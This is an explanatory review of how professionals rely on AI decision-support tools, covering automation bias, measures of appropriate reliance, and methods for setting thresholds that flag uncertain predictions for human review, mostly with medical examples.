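# How professionals respond to uncertainty displays and highlighted explanations in AI decision-support tools

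## Automation bias, appropriate reliance and how they are measured

A decision-support tool is software that gives a prediction or recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors, translators, content moderators and nurse managers use such tools. The screen often shows a confidence score, which is a number the model attaches to its own output, and sometimes highlights words in a text. Designers hope these signals will help professionals accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have studied similar questions since the 1990s, at first in cockpits.

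In an invented case, an emergency doctor opens the record of a woman who is short of breath. The tool predicts a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, with a confidence score of 72%. The words "calf swelling" and "long flight" in the nurse's note are highlighted in yellow. This is a highlighted explanation, which marks the input words that supposedly drove the prediction. The doctor has also heard a wheeze in the patient's chest, but nobody has typed that into the record. The doctor orders a scan for the clot.

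An observer couldn't tell what the tool contributed to her decision. She may have suspected a clot before she looked at the screen, the 72% may have persuaded her, or the words highlighted in yellow may have prompted her to check the leg again. The scan order also doesn't show whether she was right to follow the tool. That depends on whether the prediction was correct and on what she would have done without the tool. Reliance is hard to measure mostly because of the second condition.

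### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to make errors of commission or omission despite available evidence that the tool is wrong or has missed something. An error of commission is following wrong advice without checking it against other available information, or despite what that information shows. A doctor makes this error if she orders the scan because of the prediction, despite the wheeze, when the patient has asthma and no clot. An error of omission is failing to look for a problem that the tool didn't flag, such as when it raises no alarm for a patient with a clot and the doctor never looks for one.

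The term "automation bias" comes from aviation. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make both errors. They define the bias as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", which means that the pilot reads the message instead of the instruments.

People might miss just as much without automation, so a mistake in an automated cockpit doesn't prove that the automation caused it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that addressed this problem with 80 undergraduates, all lay participants. Each student worked through eight simulated flights, keeping a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and indicated which button to press. Out of 100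 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges never did.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for the unaided students. A tool can therefore cause strong automation bias and still do more good than harm, so counting the errors it causes is not enough to decide whether to use it.

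A second experiment in the same report suggests that the two errors respond to different remedies. Skitka had 144 students fly alone or in pairs. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" added to each instruction measurably changed either error. Students whose training explained the two errors followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 with ordinary training, but this training did not reduce omissions. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The claim about training is somewhat stronger than Skitka's figures for commission errors support. The review also links the bias to complacency, a lapse in monitoring that appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. This fits omission errors well, since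 a student busy with the joystick stops checking the gauges.

Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" for cases in which a person misses something that an alerting system did not mark. They argue that several mechanisms can cause such misses and that the word presupposes one of them, and they illustrate this with a case study from health care. The word also steers managers towards retraining the user, which does not address every cause.

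Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, uses the older term "automation bias" and requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stay aware of it. A postponement that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

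### Why more trust is not the goal

The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They estimated that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is the belief that a person or system will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is what you do with the advice. A customer may distrust a bank adviser and still accept a recommendation as the best option available, or trust the adviser and reject a particular proposal. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they need a record of people's decisions to measure reliance.

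In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system was loosely related to how often they followed its advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Scores tended to be lower among participants who made more use of the underlying evidence and higher among those who made more use of the system's explanations. These are only correlations, but they give designers a reason not to treat a rising score on such a scale as success, because it could rise while users check less.

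Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, argue against trying to maximise trust directly. Decision-makers need to know which predictions to trust, and a display can make them accept more predictions overall without helping them tell which ones deserve it. The paper cites an earlier deception-detection experiment by Lai and Tan, also without professionals, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people on their own 51%. Showing the prediction, the model's accuracy or various explanations improved people's decisions, but each also made people more willing to accept the model's answer when it was wrong. When a model is that much more accurate than its users, any feature that makes them accept its answers more often will appear to work well.

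Researchers aim for appropriate reliance, in which professionals accept advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

### Two reliance rates from 100 cases

In a hypothetical example, a doctor and a tool each answer yes or no in the same 100 cases. The doctor first answers on her own, then sees the tool's answer and may change hers.

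| Who was right before the advice | Cases | Doctor's final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor and tool | 65 | 65 |
| Tool only | 20 | 12 |
| Doctor only | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 |

On her own, the doctor is right in 75 cases, and the tool is right in 85. With the tool's advice, she is right in 81, assuming she keeps her answer whenever the tool agrees with it. The net gain is six because she corrected twelve of her mistakes but abandoned six answers that had been right.

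Schemmer and colleagues define two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who was wrong at first switched to the right answer when the advice was right. In this example it is 12 of 20 cases, or 0.60, and the other eight are under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first kept that answer when the advice was wrong. Here it is 4 of 10 cases, or 0.40, and the other six are over-reliance. Both rates exclude the 70 cases of agreement, because a person who gives the same answer before and after matching advice could be relying on the tool or on herself.

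The doctor's final accuracy then follows from the two rates:

correct answers = 65 + (20 × relative AI reliance) + (10 × relative self-reliance)

With rates of 0.60 and 0.40, this gives 65 + 12 + 4 = 81. Perfect rates would give 95. Always following the tool means rates of 1 and 0, which gives 85, so this doctor would have done better to accept its answer every time. If she still accepted 60% of the helpful corrections, she would have to keep her own answer in more than eight of the ten remaining disagreements to beat the tool.

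The rates also show that the doctor is not telling good advice from bad, which the accuracy figures do not show. In disagreements, she follows the tool 60% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time (six cases of ten) when it is wrong. Following the tool in a random 60% of disagreements would, on average, have produced the same 81. Her whole improvement comes from the tool being right twice as often as she is when they disagree.

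*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses this distinction to criticize the field's usual definition of appropriate reliance. It argues that the definition lacks formal statistical grounding and can lead to contradictions, because it mixes up how often a person follows advice with how well the person can tell the cases apart. The paper separates the two losses by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. In rough terms, the doctor loses four cases (81 instead of 85) by following the tool too seldom for someone who cannot tell the cases apart, and up to ten more (85 instead of 95) by not telling them apart. She could get any of those ten right only if the cases contain some clue to the tool's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues likewise note that when errors are random and nobody could detect a pattern in them, the best policy for accuracy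 is to follow whichever party is right more often.

Schemmer and colleagues also call reliance "appropriate" only if the person with the tool outperforms both the person alone and the tool alone. The doctor does not meet this condition, scoring 81 with the tool when the tool alone scores 85. Most authors treat appropriate reliance as a matter of degree. The strict condition has the odd consequence that a clinic could benefit greatly from a tool and still never meet it, but it does guard against celebrating the doctor's rise from 75 to 81 without noticing that the tool did better alone.

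Other widely used measures include the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, the share of first decisions that people change after seeing it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that eight reported an agreement fraction and eight a switch fraction. In the example, the doctor's final decision agrees with the tool in 88 cases, and she switches in 18. Two colleagues could have the same agreement and switch fractions as she does but very different accuracy. One who switches 18 times, but only where the tool is right, ends with 93 correct answers. Another who switches in all ten disagreements where the tool is wrong, and in eight of the other twenty, ends with 73, which is worse than working alone.

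Definitions of over-reliance differ too, which makes published percentages hard to compare. Ten of the 22 studies use what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts every case of wrong advice, whatever the person's first answer was. In the example, the tool is wrong 15 times and the doctor's final answer matches it in 11 of those cases, so her over-reliance rate is 73%. Counting only the ten cases in which she was right at first gives 60%. The gap is far wider for under-reliance. Her rate is about 9% (8 of 85) if all correct recommendations count, but 40% (8 of 20) if only those given when she was wrong at first do. Another ten studies use the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues. The last two use a scheme that keeps all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and labels each as a beneficial or detrimental influence of the technology.

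One ethical reason to prefer a measure that includes the doctor's first answer is that it distinguishes a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis because of the tool from one who would have been wrong anyway. The traditional count counts both cases the same way.

Publishing one combined score is also not enough, because the score can rise without people overriding wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

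### What each kind of study can show

Computing the two rates requires a correct answer for every case and a first decision made without advice. Of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this two-step procedure and four showed the advice from the start, with some using both. Asking people to commit to a decision first may change how they treat the advice that follows. The two-step procedure also does not match a workplace where the prediction is already on the screen when the professional opens the file.

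Vignette surveys are the cheapest design. Respondents read a written case and choose what they would do, and the researcher can change one detail at a time. Skitka used vignettes to find out why people follow wrong instructions. Each scenario gave the reliability of the automation and of the ordinary gauges as 99%, 80% or 50%, so respondents who sided with the automation when it was less reliable could not have done so simply because they failed to look. Vignettes are poorly suited to studying omission errors, however, because they present all the relevant facts to a reader who has nothing else to attend to.

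*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, describes a randomised trial that also used written cases. Physicians with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, which was not a reliable difference. The model alone scored 92%. The results are clear for written cases, and they are a reason not to infer a doctor's performance from a model's.

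In a reader study, professionals interpret real past cases, often scans, with and without the tool. Because the correct answers are already known, the researcher can report accuracy separately for cases where the tool was right and where it was wrong. Much of the evidence that wrong suggestions mislead clinicians, for instance in mammography, comes from studies of this kind. Sánchez grades such experiments as "signals", good for raising a hypothesis, because readers in a simulated session, with no patient waiting on the answer, do not work as they would in a clinic.

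Reliance is hard to measure when a tool makes few mistakes, because a reader might see only two or three errors in an afternoon. Researchers therefore plant errors, either by scripting the advice (seven of the 22 studies simulated the AI) or by choosing cases that the model got wrong. Schemmer and colleagues chose cases this way in a study of 199 lay participants who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their model was right 86% of the time, but they picked the 16 reviews so that half the advice was wrong. Without explanations, participants switched to correct advice in 30% of the cases where they had first been wrong, and kept their answer despite wrong advice in 72% of the cases where they had first been right. Those rates are informative, but the participants' 54% accuracy with the tool is not an estimate of what they would achieve with a model that errs one time in seven. The rates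 may also shift, because people who keep getting bad advice have reason to grow warier than users who seldom see any.

Field studies observe professionals handling real cases with real consequences. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a randomised trial in which a model analysed live emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and sooner, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who worked without them. This looks like under-reliance, and Hildt interprets it that way, but nobody has studied the dispatchers' reasons. They may have distrusted alerts that came with no explanation, had too little training, or grown tired of false alarms. Such a trial measures the outcome that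 matters but provides little evidence about the step at which the advice failed to have an effect.

Sánchez cites a study of colonoscopy in which doctors working unaided found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill through relying on the tool. Without random assignment, however, a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that changes in the patients or the workload explain the drop.

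Another weakness of experiments designed to measure reliance rates is their choice of participants. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed recruited novices, mostly crowd workers, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. A crowd worker guessing at hotel reviews has little knowledge to check the tool against, whereas an emergency doctor can compare its output with the wheeze she heard when examining the patient.

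## How the threshold for flagging an uncertain prediction is chosen

The emergency doctor's tool gave a confidence score of 72%. Someone had already decided whether her screen would mark a prediction with that score as uncertain. The flagging threshold is the probability at which the mark appears or disappears. Tools that make yes-or-no predictions usually need two thresholds, because a very low score indicates as much confidence as a very high one. The range between them is the review band, and cases inside it go to a person as uncertain.

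In selective prediction, the tool withholds its prediction for some cases and tells the user it has done so. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) note in *Second opinion needed* that a tool can also abstain and still display its output, since abstaining is meant to prompt human review. Both designs can use the same thresholds.

### Where the score comes from

Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible answer, and the simplest confidence score is that probability. Values near 0 or 1 count as confident and values near 0.5 as unsure. This score doesn't show whether the probability itself may be unstable. Kompa and colleagues give an example with two heart patients. They resampled a dataset 1,000 times, fitted a simple statistical model to each version and measured how much each patient's estimated risk varied. One patient had a risk of 55% with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points,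 and the other had a risk of 65% with a standard deviation of 15.3. Kompa and colleagues would flag the patient at 65% for more information, although a rule based on closeness to 50% would flag the other patient first.

For neural networks, designers can measure this instability by running one network repeatedly with random parts switched off, or by training several networks from different starting points. The score is the amount of disagreement among the runs, so it misses errors that all the runs share. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021), in *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, trained 50 networks for each of several diagnostic tasks and measured how evenly their predictions split. When the task was to detect whether a patient had any of a list of chronic diseases, all 50 networks gave the same prediction for 86% of patients, so a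 rule based on disagreement could send at most 14% to a doctor. Sending those patients to a doctor raised the F1 score for the remaining patients, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, only from 0.70 to 0.73, because many of the mistakes were unanimous.

A language model can also state its confidence in words or numbers. In *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, Strong, Men and Noble (2024) built a system in which a language model reads reports of spinal scans, judges whether a narrowing is present and ends with a probability such as "60%". They compared this stated probability with a score from a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states (its internal activations). In the version tuned for the task, the stated probabilities were off by 27 percentage points on average, and the hidden-state scores were off by one point.

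Rahgozar and Mortezaagha (2026), in *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening*, looked instead at hedging by a language model. The model read titles and abstracts to decide which papers belonged in a systematic review, a study that collects all the research on a question. It hedged or reported less than high confidence on 22.2% of records. The researchers gave it a separate classifier's scores for those records and asked it to reconsider, and they report that it never changed a decision. They conclude that such models cannot resolve their own uncertain cases.

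That exact zero needs checking because it is hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. The two-step procedure made a second request for a fifth of the records, yet used no more text per record than the single-step procedure. The two procedures also differed in accuracy, although both began with the same prompt and supposedly no decisions changed. It is probably safer to conclude only that the share of records on which the model hedged did not rise and fall with the share on which the classifier was uncertain, so the two signals may reflect different difficulties.

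### Calibration and the correction for prevalence

A tool is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at 80% turn out to be true. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort predictions into ten bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of cases that were true. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases. The result is the expected calibration error, the measure used for the 27-point and one-point figures in the spinal study.

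Strong and colleagues show that expected calibration error can hide serious errors when a condition is rare. About 95% of their labels were negative, so most predictions fell into the lowest bin and dominated the average. Suppose a tool correctly gives 950 patients a 2% risk of illness, but gives another 50 patients an 80% risk when only 20 of them are ill. The scores for those 50 are 40 percentage points too high, yet the expected calibration error is two points. Strong and colleagues propose giving sparse bins more weight, which raises the measured error of the hidden-state score from 0.01 to 0.08.

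Designers can often correct a miscalibrated score by rescaling it using cases the model did not train on. Temperature scaling, a common method, stretches or compresses all of a model's scores with a single fitted number. For a yes-or-no prediction from one model, this changes the probabilities but not the order of the cases. A clinic that always reviews its 30 least certain cases would therefore flag the same patients after rescaling, while one with a fixed upper threshold of 75% might flag different patients.

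Even a well-calibrated score can be wrong in a new place. Developers often train a model on roughly equal numbers of patients with and without a condition, because a rare condition otherwise gives the model few examples to learn from. The scores then fit a population in which half the patients are ill. The correction uses odds, which are the probability of the condition divided by the probability of its absence:

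corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of the condition in the clinic ÷ odds in the training data)

A score of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. At a training prevalence of 50%, the odds of the condition are 1 to 1, and in a clinic where 10% of patients have it, they are 1 to 9. The corrected odds are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 0.31. If the emergency doctor's tool had also been trained at 50% prevalence and used where prevalence is 10%, its 72% would become 22%.

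This calculation uses Bayes' rule and assumes that ill patients' data follow the same pattern in both places, as do healthy patients' data, so that only the proportions of ill and healthy patients differ. Kompa and colleagues call this label shift. If the clinic also sees milder cases or uses another scanner, the formula no longer gives the right answer.

The effect can be large, as in the heart-attack data of Liu and colleagues. They had 6,183 discharge summaries from patients who had suffered a heart attack and 51,093 from patients who had not. They kept only 7,622 of the negative summaries, which raised the prevalence of heart attacks from 11% to 45%. A calibrated score of 0.80 in the reduced data would correspond to about 0.37 in the full set. Liu and colleagues also tested their system on the reduced data, so a hospital with the original mix of patients should not expect the same share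 of deferred cases.

### The cost rule

If a tool's probabilities are calibrated, its designer can derive the review band from the penalty assigned to each outcome. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces this approach to Chow, who in 1970 formalised the trade-off between errors and rejections when each rejection has an explicit penalty. In the simplest version, which Kompa and colleagues set out, a correct answer has no penalty, a wrong one has a penalty of 1, and declining to answer has a fixed penalty between 0 and 1. If the penalty for declining is 0.1, the tool should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be correct.

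In medicine the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. For the suspected blood clot, let a miss cost 10, a false alarm 2 and a review by a specialist 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, and only their ratios matter. Assume for now that the specialist is always right. If p is the probability of a clot, the expected costs are:

- treat as no clot: 10p
- treat as a clot: 2(1 − p)
- send to review: 0.5

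Let p be the probability that the patient has a clot. The expected loss is 10p if she is treated as having no clot, 2(1 − p) if she is treated as having one, and 0.5 if the case is reviewed. Review therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.05 and 0.75. The doctor's 72%, taken at face value, falls just inside this range, since going straight to treatment has an expected loss of 0.56, slightly more than the 0.5 for review.

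Without a reviewer, the best cut-off between the two actions would be 2/12, or about 0.17, because a miss costs five times as much as a false alarm. The band surrounds this cut-off and is not centred on 0.5. Its width depends heavily on the cost of a review. If a review costs 1 instead of 0.5, the band shrinks to between 0.10 and 0.50, and above a cost of about 1.67 no case is worth reviewing.

The calculation assumes that people follow the predictions outside the band. A doctor using a decision-support tool still makes every decision, so for her this means accepting unflagged predictions with little checking. If she examines every case with equal care, the flag produces none of the calculated savings.

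Specialists also make mistakes. Suppose the reviewer misses 20% of true clots and raises a false alarm for 10% of the other patients. The expected loss from a review is then the original 0.5, plus 0.20 × 10 × p for misses and 0.10 × 2 × (1 − p) for false alarms, or 0.7 + 1.8p in total. Setting this equal to the expected loss from each action without review gives new limits of about 0.085 (0.7/8.2) and 0.34 (1.3/3.8).

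| Reviewer's miss rate | Reviewer's false-alarm rate | Review band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.05 to 0.75 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.085 to 0.34 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.10 to 0.27 |
| 60% | 10% | none |

Most of the loss is at the upper end. At a clot probability of 0.6, treating the patient has an expected cost of 0.8, while review by a specialist who misses one clot in five has an expected cost of 1.78, mostly from clots the specialist would wrongly dismiss. A designer who assumes a perfect reviewer would therefore send many patients with probable clots for a review that makes their care worse on average.

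Errors in the score and in the assumptions about the reviewer can add up. An uncorrected score of 0.80 lies above every band in the table, so the tool would not flag it. The corrected score of 0.31 would be flagged for a reviewer who misses 20% of clots, because it lies inside that reviewer's band, but not for one who misses 30%, because it lies above that band.

The table still assumes that the reviewer errs equally often on easy and hard cases. Konuk, Welch and colleagues found in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that doctors reading ultrasound images of ovarian tumours also made more errors on the cases where the model was less certain. The doctors did better than the model on its least certain cases, so referral is worthwhile, but using their average error rate overstates how well they would do on those cases. Deferring a case to a clinician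 may also change how often the clinician errs.

### Target error rates and fixed capacity

Many organisations can agree on a tolerable error rate even when they can't agree on how to weigh the harm of a missed clot. They can then read the threshold off a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. To draw the curve, a researcher sorts test cases by the model's confidence, removes the least certain ones step by step and records the error rate among the rest. Suppose a tool errs on 10% of all cases, on 5% of the 80% it is most confident about and on 2% of the 60% it is most confident about. A clinic with a target of 5% would let the tool answer 80% of cases and flag the rest.

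Kompa and colleagues point out that designers can convert a target rule into a cost rule and vice versa. A clinic that picks a 5% target has therefore also set a cost for review, even if nobody calculated it.

The method works only if confident predictions are more often correct. Doku proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the answered cases if and only if no range of scores has higher accuracy than the scores above it. A designer can check this condition on held-out cases before setting a threshold.

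The curve also leaves out what happens to the flagged cases. Konuk and colleagues point out that if errors on the cases a model answers keep falling as it answers fewer, never answering appears to be the best policy. They propose a joint curve that counts every error, whether by the model or a doctor. They tested it on ultrasound examinations from 20 centres in eight countries, which 66 doctors had assessed, with about 14 doctors for each examination. Combined performance was best at an intermediate referral rate and worsened when more cases went to doctors.

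The best share of cases for the model to answer depended on the uncertainty score. When the model read first, one type of network did best answering 60% of cases, while a standard network with temperature scaling did best answering 95%. The second model had unremarkable results on the usual measures of calibration and uncertainty but performed best when the doctors' decisions were included. A low calibration error alone is therefore a poor reason to prefer one score for choosing which cases to refer. The reported peak performance is probably somewhat inflated, because Konuk and colleagues appear to have located each peak on the same test cases on which they report it.

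Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when to defer instead of setting a cut-off by hand. The network takes the 50 predictions and two measures of their spread and outputs a diagnosis or a deferral. A weight in its training objective controls how readily it defers. In the heart-attack task, lowering this weight from 1.31 to 1.23 raised the share of deferred patients from 38% to 56% and the F1 score on the remaining patients from 0.88 to 0.92. Someone still has to choose the weight, and the experiments give no reason to prefer one value. The reported score for the whole patient group assumes that doctors diagnose every deferred patient correctly, the same optimistic assumption that gave the widest band in the clot example.

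A department may instead set the threshold by how many cases its staff can review. If specialists can review 30 cases a day, the tool ranks the day's cases by uncertainty and flags the top 30. This requires only a good ranking, not calibrated probabilities, and it keeps the workload predictable. However, the threshold moves with the caseload, so on a day with many uncertain cases, some will go unflagged that would have been reviewed on a day with fewer.

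Ranking by closeness to 0.5 is also wrong when errors have unequal costs. With the illustrative costs and a perfect reviewer, review helps more when acting without it has a higher expected cost. For a patient with a 0.50 probability of a clot, the lower-cost action is to treat her as having one, at an expected cost of 1. For a patient with a probability of 0.10, it is to treat her as having no clot, also at an expected cost of 1. The two patients deserve the same priority, although ranking by distance from 0.5 treats the first as maximally uncertain and the second as fairly safe. A patient with a probability of about 0.17 would gain most from review.

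### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers that contains the true one at a guaranteed rate. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use the size of this set to decide when to defer to an expert. The model's prediction stands if the set contains one answer, but if it contains several, the system sends the case to the expert with the best record of telling those answers apart.

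To build the sets, the designer takes labelled cases that were not used to train the model and computes the model's error on each, for example one minus the probability it gave the true answer. For a 90% guarantee, the designer finds the value below which about 90% of these errors fall. If that value is 0.7, the set for each new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. A yes-or-no case gets both answers when its probability of yes is between 0.3 and 0.7, which creates a review band centred on 0.5.

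If the model is stronger and the value is 0.4, an answer needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set, so a case scored at 0.5 gets an empty set. Bary and colleagues treat this as a sign of ambiguity and defer the case. With two other scoring methods, an empty set usually indicates extreme confidence, so they accept the model's prediction. A hospital that buys such a system would need to know which scoring method it uses.

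The guarantee holds for almost any model, even one with poorly calibrated scores. It requires only that new cases be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source. But it holds only on average across all cases. Kompa and colleagues compare it to telling a patient the average survival rate for her cancer when she wants to know her own chances, and note that a general guarantee for each individual case is impossible. If 10% of patients have a disease, a method could leave out the true answer for all of them and still reach 90% coverage.

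The guarantee covers all cases together, so the unflagged predictions can be wrong more often than it suggests. In a yes-or-no task, the set for a flagged case contains both answers and therefore always includes the true one, so every failure is among the unflagged cases. If the tool flags 40 of 100 cases and the sets fail in 10, then 10 of the 60 unflagged predictions, or nearly 17%, could be wrong under a "90%" guarantee.

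Someone has to choose the permitted failure rate. A lower rate generally produces larger sets and more work for the experts. Bary and colleagues tried different rates on 700 further labelled cases and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy, which is justified if all mistakes matter equally. They tested the method on everyday photographs labelled by members of the public and on images of skin lesions with simulated experts, so the results do not show how dermatologists would perform with it.

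### Learning from the errors of both sides

The rules described so far either make assumptions about the reviewer or leave the reviewer out. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that instead measures the reviewer's accuracy on past cases. For each case, it needs the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It does not need the images or access to the diagnostic model's internals, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

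CoDoC estimates how the model's scores are distributed in four groups: patients with the disease whom the clinician identified, patients with the disease whom the clinician missed, healthy patients whom the clinician correctly cleared, and healthy patients whom the clinician wrongly diagnosed. From these distributions it calculates, for each score, whether the clinician or the model is more likely to be right. Users set how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm. The system defers to the clinician at the scores where the clinician has the advantage.

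A simpler approach is to try many pairs of thresholds on past cases and keep the best. With few cases, many pairs give exactly the same result, so the data give no reason to choose one over another. CoDoC smooths the four distributions first, which produces a single pair. The two approaches performed almost identically with large tuning sets, and smoothing did better with a small one. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* states that a few hundred examples are typically enough. That seems optimistic for screening, because 2% of cases in the British data used to fit CoDoC were cancers, so 300 cases would contain about six.

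In British breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. Dvijotham and colleagues simulated a system that either accepted the model's answer or deferred to this procedure. At one setting, it found 71.0% of cancers, compared with 67.6% for the human readers alone. Another setting kept detection the same while reducing the number of women called back from 48 to 41 per 1,000 and human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

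The tuberculosis results are more useful for deciding whether to have a review band at all. Five commercial systems read chest X-rays from Bangladesh, and all five outperformed the radiologists. Deferral still improved three of them, adding 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points to the share of people without tuberculosis who were correctly cleared, but it did not help the two strongest. Dvijotham and colleagues then let the method use up to ten separate deferral ranges and learn from the test answers, which should have inflated its benefit, and still found almost no gain. For those two products and those radiologists, no confidence threshold would have been worth using.

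These results come from a simulation based on historical records. It reuses the opinion a clinician gave in ordinary work and assumes the clinician would give the same opinion after a deferral.

### Two thresholds and the reasons for them

The screening benchmark of Rahgozar and Mortezaagha uses a typical conventional threshold. Their classifier marks a record as "maybe" when the probabilities of inclusion and exclusion differ by less than 0.15. Since the two add up to 1, this means an inclusion probability between 0.425 and 0.575. They applied this threshold to eight reviews of drug treatments with almost 7,000 records in total, of which 5.3% were relevant.

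The rule marked 145 of every 1,000 records, including 11 of the 53 relevant ones. A random 145 would have included about eight. The researchers also tried a looser rule based on entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the answers. This rule, equivalent to marking records with probabilities from about 0.32 to 0.68, marked 422 per 1,000, including 28 relevant ones. These counts do not show how many of the classifier's mistakes each rule marked, because a relevant record that the classifier confidently includes does not need a mark.

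Rahgozar and Mortezaagha used the software's default of 0.15 for two reviews, one in which 1.6% of records were relevant and one in which 27% were, and they leave tuning to later work. Under the cost rule, a band centred on 0.5 makes sense only if both mistakes are equally bad, and this one would imply that checking a record is 42.5% as bad as getting it wrong. Few review teams would accept either assumption, since missing a relevant study can distort a review's conclusions while reading an irrelevant abstract takes a minute. A band at much lower probabilities would suit them better.

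The classifier's second uncertainty test compared a paper's text with its position among similar papers. It was meant to flag papers with a similarity score below zero, but the lowest score in the benchmark was 0.05, so it never flagged anything. Plotting the scores beforehand would have revealed the problem.

No human reviewers took part in the benchmark. The flags determined which records the language model received with the classifier's scores attached, and adding scores in this selective way produced no statistically significant change on any measure. Rahgozar and Mortezaagha still recommend it because it adds only 5% to the cost. They also suggest that teams widen or narrow the band to suit the number of human reviewers they have, which would at least give the threshold a justification that the default lacks.

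Strong and colleagues tested some of the choices in their guided deferral system and made others by convention. Their combined score is the average of the language model's stated probability and the hidden-state score. They weight the two equally "for simplicity", but note that a designer could fit the weights to data. The combined score classified the spinal reports best, with an F1 of 0.94, against 0.93 for the hidden-state score and 0.88 for the stated probability. However, they use the hidden-state score alone to decide which cases to defer. Classifying with the combined score and deferring with the hidden-state score outperformed using the hidden-state score for both when the system deferred fewer than 5% of cases, though the difference was significant only by a lenient statistical standard.

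For a pilot study with people, Strong and colleagues deferred the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases (5.6%), slightly outside the range in which they had found the advantage. They chose the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5, which again treats a missed narrowing and a false alarm as equally serious. Thirty cases is a manageable number for an experiment, but it is no guide to how many a hospital should defer. Strong and colleagues leave that decision to each site, based on its operational constraints and risk tolerance.

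### When the data shift

Even a carefully chosen threshold may not suit data that differ from the data used to choose it. The problem is easiest to fix when only prevalence changes, because the odds correction can repair the scores. When the patients, equipment or working practices change, the same score may correspond to a different error rate, and no simple formula gives the new rate. Conformal guarantees generally fail too, although Kompa and colleagues cite an extension for cases where the mix of patients changes but the relationship between their features and the diagnosis does not.

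Konuk and colleagues tested their ovarian tumour models on data from hospitals and ultrasound machines that were absent from the training data. The models alone no longer outperformed doctors, as they had on familiar data. Combining model and doctor still outperformed either alone, but required more referrals than before. The researchers warn that a threshold chosen on the original validation data may not transfer to new sites, and recommend collecting new cases at each site to calibrate the model.

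When a mammography model performed worse on a new American population, Dvijotham and colleagues refitted only the deferral rule, using 8,783 local cases that included 139 cancers. The refitted system beat the single human reader, finding 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers at one setting, and it needed 55% fewer human readings. A hospital may therefore be able to adapt a product it cannot retrain, if it has enough local cases with confirmed diagnoses. A change of staff seems to matter less, since in the British data the system improved on every reader whose opinions had not been used to fit it.

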